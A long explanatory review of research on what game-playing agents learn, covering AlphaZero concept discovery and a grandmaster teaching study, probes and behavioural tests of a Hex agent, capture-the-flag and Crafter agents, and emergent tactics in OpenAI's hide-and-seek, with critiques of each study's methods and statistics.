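Probes for known chess concepts left most of AlphaZero's later layers unexplained. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched those layers for ideas that nobody had labelled, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The team included McGrath and again had access to the network itself. The journal version appeared in March 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

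### Contrasting good lines with inferior ones

Without labels, the researchers used AlphaZero's tree search to detect when an idea was present. From any position, the search produces a preferred line of moves and replies, and also explores lines that it rates lower or visits less. If the preferred line carries out a plan, the idea behind the plan should be more strongly present along that line than along an inferior one.

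The researchers represent an idea as a direction v, a list of weights with one weight for each activation in a layer. The weighted sum v·z then measures how strongly the idea is present in a position with activations z. They look for the v that makes ‖v‖₁ as small as possible while meeting this condition:

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for the inferior line. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, as in McGrath and colleagues' probe. (Written this way, a v of all zeros would pass, so a working version has to require some minimum difference.)

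Suppose a layer has only three activations, which are 2, 1 and 5 in the preferred line and 2, 3 and 1 in the inferior one, and the required difference is 1. The third activation differs most between the lines, by 4, so the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights puts 0.25 on it and zero on the others.

Some good plans prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For those, the researchers reverse the inequality. They drop pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. They also add inferior lines that branch off a move or more later, so v has to separate the preferred line from several similar ones.

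Those later branches are a useful precaution, because comparing two lines can easily turn up a coincidental difference. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models what distinguished the positions after Stockfish's best move from those after a weaker one. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the two sets perfectly. But it is still true after a later mistake loses the advantage, so it can't be the reason for the advantage.

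Finding a direction that meets the conditions is, by itself, weak evidence that it represents an idea. The layer that supplied many of the directions has thousands of activations, and a handful of lines of play imposes far fewer conditions, so a solution will nearly always exist. The researchers acknowledge that many of their directions may represent familiar concepts or fit only a single position.

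A signal that works across many positions is much harder to find. Poupart (2024) extended the method to Leela Chess Zero in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* and trained a linear probe to tell preferred lines from inferior ones. The probe's best F1 score (a single number that combines misses and false alarms) was 0.58 on unseen examples. Guessing would score about 0.5 if the two kinds of line were equally common. The case for Schut and colleagues' ideas therefore depends mostly on how they filtered the directions.

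The researchers first selected positions from AlphaZero's own games where the policies of two versions, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed on the best move. AlphaZero probably learned the concepts behind these disagreements late in training, after the basics.

### Teaching a weaker network

The next filter keeps an idea only if another network can learn it from examples. For each direction, the researchers collected "prototypes", other positions whose preferred and inferior lines meet the same conditions. They randomly split the prototypes into a teaching set and a test set.

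The student was an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero, the latest one that chose the same move as the teacher in less than 20% of the test positions. It could therefore play chess but presumably had not learned the idea. The researchers trained it to match the teacher's move probabilities on the teaching set, then counted how often the two chose the same move on the test set. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

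This stage removed 97.6% of the directions. In the examples the researchers plot, the student reached a level after 50 passes through a small set of prototypes that AlphaZero had reached after between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. The student had never seen the test positions, so it can't have memorised the answers.

However, students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than students taught with random positions. At least part of what students learn from the prototypes seems to be general chess skill rather than the one idea the prototypes are meant to share.

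### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

Grandmasters may already know a teachable idea, so the researchers tested for novelty. They ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and compared the activations.

Across thousands of positions, activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, ranks these directions from most to least variation. The amounts of variation are the spectrum of that set of games. The novelty test measures how well a combination of the leading directions from each set of games can represent a given idea.

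The researchers kept an idea only if AlphaZero's vocabulary left a smaller error than the human vocabulary at every vocabulary size they tried. This removed a further 27.1% of the directions that had passed the teaching test. In an invented example, a layer has three activations and the idea is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). Human games vary most in the first activation and then in the second, while AlphaZero's games vary most in the third and then in the first. With one direction each, the human vocabulary captures the 0.6 and misses the 0.8, and AlphaZero's does the reverse. With two each, the human vocabulary still misses the 0.8 and AlphaZero's misses nothing, so AlphaZero's error is smaller at both sizes.

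The researchers also counted the independent directions in each set of games. In the last layer of the network's main body, AlphaZero's games had 8,269 and human games had 7,857. In the raw input, the counts were 728 and 730, so by this measure the difference does not come from a wider range of input patterns.

A direction that passes the test is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but it is not necessarily unknown to humans. Grandmasters may rarely reach a certain kind of position and still know exactly what to do in it. The directions also came from AlphaZero's games, which may give its vocabulary an advantage in the test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that judging novelty is partly subjective, and that an idea that seems new may be a known one applied in unfamiliar circumstances.

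### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

In one of the published puzzles, White is to play on move 9. The grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5. Black pushes a pawn from h7 to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop drops back to e3. The position is now the same as after the grandmaster's move, with Black to play, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

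Black then castles, the players exchange pieces in the centre, and White lets Black take the queen for only a knight and a bishop. White continues developing instead of winning the material back at once. White is better because the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king, and the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

Schut and colleagues describe the idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to gain lasting positional advantages. In another puzzle for the same idea, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers admit that the connection between the two puzzles isn't obvious. Their description would also fit a great deal of good chess. They graphed how the direction relates to labelled concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces, both familiar to any club player.

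*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, offers a simpler explanation of the first puzzle. Strong players already know about provoking a weakness, and they may miss the bishop move because they overlook something in the variations that follow. If so, AlphaZero's advantage here is mainly calculation. Calculation can't fully explain it, because the researchers chose positions where the two versions' policies disagreed before any search. But the solution they showed the players came from the search, and the study doesn't separate the policy's contribution from the search's.

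### The grandmaster study

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who have all held a world title. The published scores are anonymous. Kramnik had already studied hundreds of AlphaZero's games for McGrath and colleagues, so at least one player already knew its style.

Each player worked on three or four ideas, and no two players had the same set. In phase 1 they solved four puzzles per idea. In phase 2 they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3 they were tested on new puzzles for the same ideas. The researchers assigned puzzles to phases 1 and 3 at random and never told the players which idea a puzzle belonged to. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player seems to include the phase 1 puzzles twice.

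| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The article prints +6 for the fourth player, which would be right if the score were 7 out of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the thirteen ideas, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On the idea behind the queen sacrifice, the score rose from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4.

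The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per idea. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. That error looks too small, because thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight rises and two falls, have a standard error of at least 0.32. At best, the gain is just over two and a half standard errors above zero, so it may well be real, but the margin is much smaller than the reported error implies. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

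### Other reasons the scores could have risen

The article describes no control group, so the players may have improved for reasons that have little to do with the thirteen ideas.

The most worrying of these is priming. The researchers picked positions on which two very strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, and many of the solutions go against normal human principles. A player who has just seen a dozen such solutions may start to distrust the natural move, which would help on every puzzle in phase 3, regardless of the idea it tested. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for unusual moves anyway, but that is hard to reconcile with one player's initial score of 0 out of 12.

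The players may also have learned something general from AlphaZero's lines. Grandmasters regularly improve by studying engine lines without anyone extracting concepts first. The experiment with student networks used random AlphaZero positions as a comparison, but the human experiment had no such comparison. A second group of players could have studied lines from random positions in phase 2 and then taken the same final test.

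The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty between phases. Random assignment removes deliberate bias, but with about eight puzzles per idea, the harder ones could easily have landed in phase 1. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) addresses this by rotating the puzzles. It divided 30 puzzles into three blocks and gave different groups of players different blocks with no guidance, human-written guidance and guidance from a language model, so that every puzzle appeared under every condition.

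The scoring also complicates the result, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. In the Ruy Lopez, separate training runs of AlphaZero settled on different moves of about equal strength. If a puzzle has two good moves, a higher score may partly reflect that the grandmasters got better at predicting which one AlphaZero would choose.

The grandmasters' comments don't settle the matter either. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but people tend to like explanations. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught forks and pins to online workers, giving some a real explanation of each recommended move, some an empty one ("This move is the most advantageous") and some none. They concluded that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of quality. World champions are more critical than online workers, but expert approval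 is a noisy measure too. When Press and Golubev showed fifteen titled players pairs of explanations, the players chose the one that generalised better only 61% of the time, with a margin of error that just includes the 50% expected by chance.

A larger study that ruled all of this out would show that the positions grouped by a direction have something in common that humans can learn, but not that AlphaZero uses that direction to choose its moves. The direction served only to select the positions, and both the student networks and the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. Testing whether AlphaZero uses the direction would require weakening it inside the network and checking whether AlphaZero still plays the bishop to g5. If the grandmasters' scores had not improved, that would have been only weak evidence against AlphaZero's knowledge, since four examples and a fixed time budget may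 be too little for anyone to learn a new idea.

The student networks are therefore better evidence than the grandmasters about whether self-play produced the knowledge. They had a comparison group and were tested on unseen positions. Their results show that late training added patterns of play that an earlier checkpoint lacked but could learn from examples.

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test of human understanding, in which a person predicts how the machine's concept applies to new positions. A player who had only learned to distrust natural moves would do badly on this test. AlphaZero's code and games are still private, but Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles from the study, so others could repeat the human half of the experiment with a control group.

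## Recognising and using patterns in Hex

The chess probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network but could not show that AlphaZero uses them to choose moves. In 2022, Lovering and colleagues tested a single agent, an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex, both for whether it had learned human concepts and for whether it used them. They probed its network for nine patterns that Hex players study and built positions that the agent could win only by playing a given pattern correctly.

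### Hex and the bridge

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player owns two opposite sides and wins by joining them with a chain of stones. Stones never move or leave the board. A draw is impossible because a player can block the opponent completely only by finishing their own chain.

The basic pattern is the bridge. Seymour's strategy guide *Hex* introduces it with a game on a 9×9 board, with columns a to i and rows 1 to 9. White has stones on c6 and e5, which do not touch each other but both touch the empty cells d5 and d6. If Black plays in one of these cells, White can join the stones by playing in the other. Players therefore treat the two stones as already connected, provided White answers.

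Bridges also save time, because a single stone can advance the chain two rows. A stone on the second row is effectively connected to the edge, since it touches two edge cells and if the opponent takes one, the player can take the other. Four stones on rows 2, 4, 6 and 8 can therefore secure a link across all nine rows. The game is then decided, although the winner still has to place five more stones to complete the chain.

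Lovering and colleagues took their nine patterns from Seymour's guide and a similar collection. Two involve ladders, which are runs of forced moves along an edge. Each attacking stone threatens to reach the edge, so the defender has to block it.

| Pattern | What it means for a player |
|---|---|
| Bridge | Two stones share two empty neighbours, so the opponent cannot separate them |
| Crescent, trapezoid, span | Larger arrangements of stones and empty cells that hold together in the same way |
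| Edge | The opponent cannot cut a stone off from the side of the board |
| Bottleneck | A defensive formation holds an attacker away from the edge and leads to a ladder |
| Ladder escape | An attacker's stone already stands in the ladder's path, so the attacker gets through |
| Dead cell | An empty cell cannot affect who wins, whoever fills it |
| Captured cell | An empty cell effectively belongs to one player, who can make an opponent's stone there dead |

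### An agent with no map of the board

The agent came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), a study of how playing strength grows with computing power. Jones trained about 200 agents by self-play, starting each from random network weights and using no human games. Lovering and colleagues chose the best one for the 9×9 board. Its network has 8 layers of 512 neurons, and its search builds a tree of 64 positions for each move. When it played first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. The first player can always win with perfect play, so the agent must have made at least one mistake in each game it lost.

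Jones supplied the rules, an encoding of which cells hold stones, the search, and a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The network has less knowledge built into its structure than AlphaZero's, whose layers combine each square with the squares near it. In Jones's network, every neuron in the first layer receives every cell, so nothing in the structure indicates that d5 is next to d6. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had given their Hex agent filters shaped like a cell and its six neighbours, along with inputs marking the stones connected to each edge, so finding connection patterns inside that network would have been less surprising.

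### Probing for the patterns

For each pattern, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some without. They placed the pattern at a random spot and added random enemy stones. On the boards without it, they scattered the pattern's own stones, so that the two kinds of board could not be told apart by counting stones. This method avoids a problem with positions from human games, where concepts tend to occur together. However, the boards look unlike anything in the agent's own games.

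They measured selectivity against boards with scrambled cells. This control is stricter here than it would be for AlphaZero's network. Scrambling only renumbers the cells, and a linear probe on the raw board gives each cell its own weight, so the probe should do equally well on real and scrambled boards. The same should hold, on average, for an untrained network of Jones's type, because its random weights treat all cells alike. A clear gap between real and scrambled boards must therefore come from training.

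The connecting patterns showed such a gap. It was largest when the pattern was linked to its owner's sides of the board, so that using it would win the game, and somewhat smaller when the pattern stood alone. The bottleneck and the ladder escape had low selectivity because probes could detect them easily even on scrambled boards, perhaps because both patterns lie along the edge and have few possible placements. The probe results for those two patterns are therefore little evidence of what the agent learned.

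The immediately decisive version of a pattern was clearest in the network's last layers, and the long-range version was clearest in the middle layers. Smaller networks with two and four layers gave the same result. Lovering and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested. Recognising that a pattern wins at once requires information from the whole board, which may take more layers to gather. A decisive pattern also bears directly on the next move, which the network outputs at the end. The decisive boards also contain extra stones that link the pattern to the sides, and these may explain part of the difference.

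In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later looked for similar patterns on a much larger board. They trained a network on 19×19 Hex with 500,000 games of self-play. Some of its layers use attention, which sets how strongly the network draws on each cell when it processes another. One attention map highlighted the black stones that Black needed for a winning chain but not the irrelevant ones. Another highlighted bridge-like connections. These maps are suggestive, but the network produces 4,332 maps for every position (one per cell for each of four attention heads in three layers), and the paper shows two from Hex.

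### Positions that only the pattern wins

For the behavioural tests, Lovering and colleagues built 100 boards per pattern. They connected each player's stones to that player's sides of the board, so that whoever won the contest over the pattern would win the game. In a bridge test, White plays into one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black has to take the other or lose.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting patterns to win. Search can find such moves with little help from the network, but Lovering and colleagues also recorded the move the policy alone preferred. The policy passed more of the tests as training went on, though it lagged behind the search.

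The test depends on the opponent's threat to win. When the researchers left the threat out, the agent passed the test less often, apparently because it had time to win by a slower route. Its failures in that version don't show that it missed the pattern.

In all of the tests a chain is about to be completed, so an agent that had learned only to finish or interrupt such chains might pass many of them without distinguishing a crescent from a trapezoid. Lovering and colleagues concede this, but point out that the agent did better on some patterns than on others, and that it would still need the pattern as part of the more general rule. The differences in score are only modest evidence that the agent distinguishes the patterns, since the replies to some may be harder to find.

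The study also includes no causal intervention, so it doesn't show that the agent misplays a bridge when its network fails to represent one. The probes and the behavioural tests are therefore separate pieces of evidence about the same agent. Together they still provide more evidence than the chess probes, because the behavioural tests cover what the agent does on the board.

### Learning which cells touch

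Since the network's structure doesn't contain the layout of the board, Lovering and colleagues checked whether the network had learned it during training. The first layer has a list of weights for each cell. To compare two cells, the researchers took the dot product of their lists, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, with invented weights, a cell with (2, 1, 0) scores 3 against a cell with (1, 1, 0) and −2 against one with (−1, 0, 2). The higher score means that the network represents the first pair as more alike.

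They then listed each cell's closest matches and compared them with its actual neighbours. The two nearly agreed about three quarters of the way through the checkpoints, later matched, and then diverged slightly, mainly along two edges of the board. The network had learned the board's geometry from its own games. This is perhaps the study's strongest example of knowledge learned from scratch, since neither the input nor the network's structure supplied it. The rules did contain the geometry, but only in the code that decides when a chain is complete.

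The first layer's match with the board's true geometry began to improve about halfway through the checkpoints, after the agent had started to do better on the behavioural tests. Later layers could have encoded some of the geometry sooner, but the comparison doesn't cover them. An agent can win with a bridge before its network has learned which cells touch because the search applies the rules of Hex, so a simulation that completes a chain counts as a win regardless of what the network has learned.

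### Search first, then the network

Lovering and colleagues examined 20 checkpoints and noted when each score for the patterns first rose 5% above its starting level. Again, the behavioural tests improved before the probes did, and the search passed tests before the policy alone did. They infer that the search finds a pattern first, and that the network learns it while training to imitate the search.

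The behavioural scores improved about halfway through the series of checkpoints, which Jones saved at exponentially growing intervals of computation. Improvement therefore came well before half the computation was done. For example, if each checkpoint took twice as much computation as the last, the halfway checkpoint would come after only a thousandth of the total. Simple and complicated patterns developed at about the same time, without the clear order seen in chess. Jones also found that playing strength rose smoothly with computation, with no jump that might mark a sudden insight.

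The inference is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The network's policy and value guide the search throughout. Because the search can examine only 64 positions and the board has dozens of empty cells, it can't look closely at every move, so some of its early success may come from what the network had already learned. The correct move had begun to stand out from the alternatives before the agent passed many tests, which Lovering and colleagues attribute to "pre-conceptual" information. And a 5% rise in a behavioural score doesn't represent the same amount of learning as a 5% rise in a probe's accuracy, so the probes may just be slower to register it.

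Other experiments support the idea that networks can learn what a search finds. Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, played them out at random, and used no network. The trained network won 87 of 162 games against that search while choosing its own moves without any search. They also continued training two copies of this network. One kept learning from a search that the network itself guided. The other used REINFORCE, in which the network plays without search and makes moves more or less likely according to the result. The copy taught by search improved faster and became stronger. Jones's agents also support this idea, since ten times more computation in training made up for about fifteen times less search during play.

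In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested the transfer causally in Go and in Gomoku, where players try to get five stones in a row. They wrote a small module that steered the search towards forced moves, such as blocking an opponent about to complete a row, and switched it on or off separately during training and testing. Because the module never fed into the network directly, any effect that remained after its removal must have reached the network through the search's recommendations and the resulting games.

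| Share of forced defences found | Gomoku (9×9) | Go (19×19) |
|---|---|---|
| Module off in training and testing | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Module on in training, off in testing | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| Module on in training and testing | 100% | 99.6% |

The middle row shows that the networks learned something from the search, but much less than the search could do with the module on. (The module's design guarantees the near-perfect scores in the last row.) Training with the module improved defence by 17.3 percentage points on new examples of familiar shapes, but by only 1.3 points on shapes not covered in training. This shows that a network can learn the results of a search without learning the general idea behind them. People wrote the module, so the experiment doesn't test whether networks can discover patterns from scratch.

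Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar drawback in *Learning through Internalization*. They define internalization as changing a network's weights so that it gives the same answers as a slower procedure built on the original network, but in far fewer steps, and they cite AlphaGo Zero's search as an example. In their experiments, they trained networks to track a changing state, such as a running total, by writing out every intermediate step, and then gradually removed those steps. As the networks internalized more steps, they became less accurate on inputs unlike those in training. It is unknown whether the Hex agent has the same weakness, because Lovering and colleagues' probes and behavioural tests did not compare familiar Hex shapes with new ones.

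If the search-first account is right, the agent got the patterns by searching with the rules of Hex, and the reward only had to identify the winner. This still counts as learning without domain pretraining, because nobody gave the agent an example of a bridge. But much of the discovery came from the built-in search, and an agent without one would have to find bridges through its own wins and losses.

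### Dead cells and unrewarded knowledge

The agent's clearest failure involved cells that players should leave alone. The simplest dead cells lie in a corner formed by surrounding stones, where adding a stone doesn't make any new chain possible. Seymour advises never playing in a dead cell, because it wastes a move. Lovering and colleagues set up boards with dead or captured cells, let the agent play both sides to the end of the game, and counted a failure if it ever filled one of these cells. The agent improved during training, but by the end it still failed about a quarter of the tests.

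The likely reason is that a win is worth 1 whether it takes one more move or ten, and nothing else in the training objective rewards speed. In one position, Black had three bridges that guaranteed a win, and the agent gave nearly every move a value above 0.98. In 49 of 100 continuations from there, it took more moves than necessary. In another position, it preferred a move that delayed an immediate win by a turn. Jones could have discouraged this by discounting later rewards. With a discount of 0.99 per move, for example, a win in one move would be worth 0.99 and a win in five about 0.95. MoHex's programmers instead wrote in a rule to finish quickly.

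Human experts have more reasons than the agent to care about dead cells. Ignoring these cells leaves fewer moves to analyse, and MoHex uses a hand-made procedure that proves certain moves inferior and removes them from its search. An agent rewarded only for winning benefits from recognising dead cells only while the game is undecided, when a wasted move effectively gives the opponent a free turn. Once the game is decided, the winner can waste moves and still win, while the loser gains nothing by avoiding wasted moves.

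The tests don't separate these situations, so a failure rate of a quarter could mean that the agent lacks the knowledge or that it has no reason to use it. The probes also detected dead and captured cells less well than most connecting patterns, which suggests that the network represents them weakly, but one would expect that in either case. Some of the failures on captured cells may not be errors. Seymour notes that a player who has to finish a settled game may need to fill captured cells to complete the chain, as happens with a second-row stone that captures the two edge cells below it. A fairer test would use undecided positions in which filling a dead cell loses the game. An agent that avoided the dead cell in those positions, but filled it once the result was settled, would know what a dead cell is but have no reason to act on that knowledge in settled games.

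## Learning from reward in 3D worlds: capture the flag and hide-and-seek

Search helped the Hex agent find tactics such as the bridge. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI trained agents without search in simulated 3D worlds. These agents were model-free, so they could discover a tactic only by trying it.

Such an agent learns by comparing results with its own predictions. Suppose it predicts a total reward of 0.2 from some situation, then tries an unusual action and gets 1. Training makes that action more likely in similar situations and raises the prediction. If the action had brought 0.1, training would have made it less likely.

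### Capture the flag from pixels

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams each have a base with a flag. A player scores by carrying the opponents' flag back to their own base while their own flag is there. A player tagged by an opponent drops any flag they are carrying and is sent back to their base. A dropped flag is called stray. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

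Fifteen times a second, the agent received a first-person image of 84 × 84 pixels and chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. Its recurrent network carried some activations forward from one step to the next, which gave it a memory. The map changed from game to game, so the agent couldn't memorise a layout. The researchers trained 30 agents together for about 450,000 games, choosing teammates and opponents of similar skill from the group. On maps that neither side had seen, two trained agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than two people experienced in such games.

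Two professional games testers found a weakness by playing against a pair of agents on one fixed, complicated map. After six hours of practice they were winning consistently, because they had worked out which routes the agents preferred and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time.

### What the rewards gave away

An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, partly because the game lasts 4,500 steps and training discounted rewards by 1% for each step of delay. A win therefore counted for about 1% of its full value half a minute before the end, and for practically nothing in the opening minutes.

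The researchers addressed this problem with reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate events to guide learning. Quake III already awards points for some events: 6 for capturing the flag, 5 when a teammate captures it, 2 for tagging an opponent who has the flag, and 1 for picking up the flag, returning it or tagging any other opponent. A baseline agent trained by self-play on these points learned to play, but never reached the level of strong human players.

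The main agents used thirteen events, including seven for which the standard scheme gives no points, such as a teammate picking up the flag. Each agent began with a random weight for each event. Agents that won less often copied the network and reward weights of agents that won more often, with occasional random changes of 20% up or down. Winning therefore determined how much each event counted, but the researchers had already chosen the events and decided whether each was good or bad, and a 20% change can't turn a reward into a penalty.

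Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write in *Capture the Flag*, a post on the journal version of the paper, that the agents learned from a single signal per match, whether their team won. That is true of how the reward weights evolved, but each agent's own learning depended on rewards for flag events. An agent rewarded for picking up a flag doesn't have to discover that flags matter, but it still has to learn, without examples, what a flag looks like, where to find one and how to bring it home.

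### Forty questions about the game

To test what the agent had learned, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, giving 200 features. They then fitted linear probes to the agent's recurrent activations, using 4.5 million game situations. Twenty frames is little more than a second at most, so many of the 200 features must be nearly identical, and the test is closer to 40 questions than 200.

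The researchers scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen situation where the answer is yes than to a randomly chosen one where it is no. Guessing gives 50%. For "both flags are stray", the probe scored 91% on the trained agent and 70% on the self-play baseline. The two agents differed in memory, opponents and rewards, so the gap can't be attributed to any one of these. The researchers also probed an untrained network and several checkpoints.

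The agent learned first about its own base, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation. It may have learned about bases early partly because the indoor maps colour each base to match its team. The rest of the order resembles how the reward weights changed. Early in training, they strongly favoured picking up the flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture doubled. This is consistent with the idea that agents learn first about whatever their rewards currently emphasise, but the researchers did not test it by holding the weights fixed.

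### Neurons for flag events

Some of this knowledge ended up in single neurons. One was active only when the agent's teammate was holding a flag, and another when the opponents had taken the agent's own flag. After 45,000 games, the information about the teammate was spread over many neurons, and by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. The researchers counted a neuron as selective if one threshold on its activation gave the right answer more than 97% of the time. They found four such neurons in the main agent and two in the self-play baseline. (For a rare event this would be a weak criterion, as with checks in chess.)

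The agent had help learning the concepts that both neurons seem to represent. The game displays flag status on the screen. The network also received its latest reward as an input, and the main agents got a separate reward when a teammate picked up the flag. A neuron could therefore signal that the teammate has the flag by retaining that reward signal until the flag is captured or dropped. Still, the agent had to learn from pixels what the display meant, which is harder than reading castling rights from AlphaZero's labelled input.

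The researchers also measured which pixels most affected a neuron that signalled an opposing flag carrier. In one sequence, the pixels showing the carrier affected it most at first. After the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, the on-screen display did. This suggests that the neuron drew on both the view of the carrier and the display. The researchers did not change the neuron's activation in any of the experiments to see whether the agent would play differently.

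### Knowledge from extra training objectives

The capture-the-flag agents also trained on two side tasks, predicting upcoming rewards from a few recent images and learning how to change what appeared on the screen. The reward prediction task directly encourages a network to recognise the scenes that come before a flag event. Jaderberg and colleagues credit the agents' knowledge purely to reinforcement learning, but every agent they trained had these side tasks, so we can't tell from their results how much the agents would have learned from reward alone.

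A later study in a simpler, two-dimensional world suggests that such additions can be decisive. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and water and avoid predators on a 96 × 96 grid. The agents could see only a small part of the grid, and they earned reward for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half. A linear probe on their activations could predict their position, relative to their starting point, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future.

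The researchers present this as planning-like structure that emerged without a built-in model of the world. But they had also trained the agents to output their own position. When they removed that objective, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas. The agents did not learn their position from reward alone, even though knowing it would have helped them earn reward.

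Training a network to predict can produce such knowledge without any human data. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) examined networks that learn to predict the next screen of an Atari game from an agent's own experience. Linear probes could read the state of the game from the networks' representations almost as well as more powerful probes could, and changing the representations confirmed that the networks used them.

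### Rules that the reward leaves out

A reward can mark a goal without specifying how to reach it, so learning the conditions for reaching a goal is a better test of discovery than learning which goals are rewarded. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Their agent got 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, and gained or lost 0.1 points when its health rose or fell. The agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, but the reward doesn't specify this rule.

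The researchers took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to collect its first diamond of the game. They made four versions of each, with or without the diamond and with or without the pickaxe, and compared the values the agent assigned to them. The version with both had the highest value in 95.6% of cases. In the same test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%.

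This is weaker evidence than it seems. A network that added 0.5 to the value for a diamond and 0.1 for a pickaxe would always assign the highest value to the version with both, even if it represented no connection between the two. A stricter test would compare how much the diamond adds to the value with and without the pickaxe.

Naderi and colleagues did make that kind of comparison for water and food. They measured how much visible water added to the value at high and low levels of health and thirst. In 82.3% of situations, it added most when the agent was both weak and thirsty. The figure for food was 83.2%. Fixed bonuses can't produce this pattern, so the network must have connected each resource with the agent's need for it.

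The value estimate also relied on a shortcut. This agent had no memory, and it seems to have used the items it was carrying to estimate how many rewards were left. Replacing an early inventory with a late one lowered the value in both early and late situations in 89.1% of paired tests. The shortcut could hide the rule that mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe. The agent typically gave a scene with stone a lower value when it had the pickaxe than when it didn't.

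Changing the reward changed what the agent achieved in the same world. The first agent walked into lava in 69% of games, which ended the game without a penalty, whereas losing health slowly was penalized. A second agent, trained with a 2-point penalty for dying, stopped doing this and became much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants, the two hardest achievements. Naderi and colleagues trained only one agent with each reward, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

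### Shelters and ramps in hide-and-seek

The reward in hide-and-seek gave agents much less guidance. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated 3D space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, hiders got 1 point if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and seekers got the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. They got no reward for touching a box or a ramp. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team scored.

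The agents learned through self-play, and each team's new tactics pushed the other to develop counters. At first, hiders ran and seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After another 10 million games, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building their shelter.

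The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in all, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while it holds the box it is standing on. In the sixth phase, the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter, which shows how closely the agents had adapted to this simulator, including where it doesn't resemble real physics.

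The agents had a good deal of built-in help. They received the position and velocity of each object in view, the sizes of boxes and 30 distance readings instead of pixels, so they did not have to learn to pick out a box from an image. They also had ready-made actions for grabbing and locking. During training, the value network could see everything, including objects hidden from the agent. When the researchers removed this full view and kept the same computing budget, the agents never got past using ramps.

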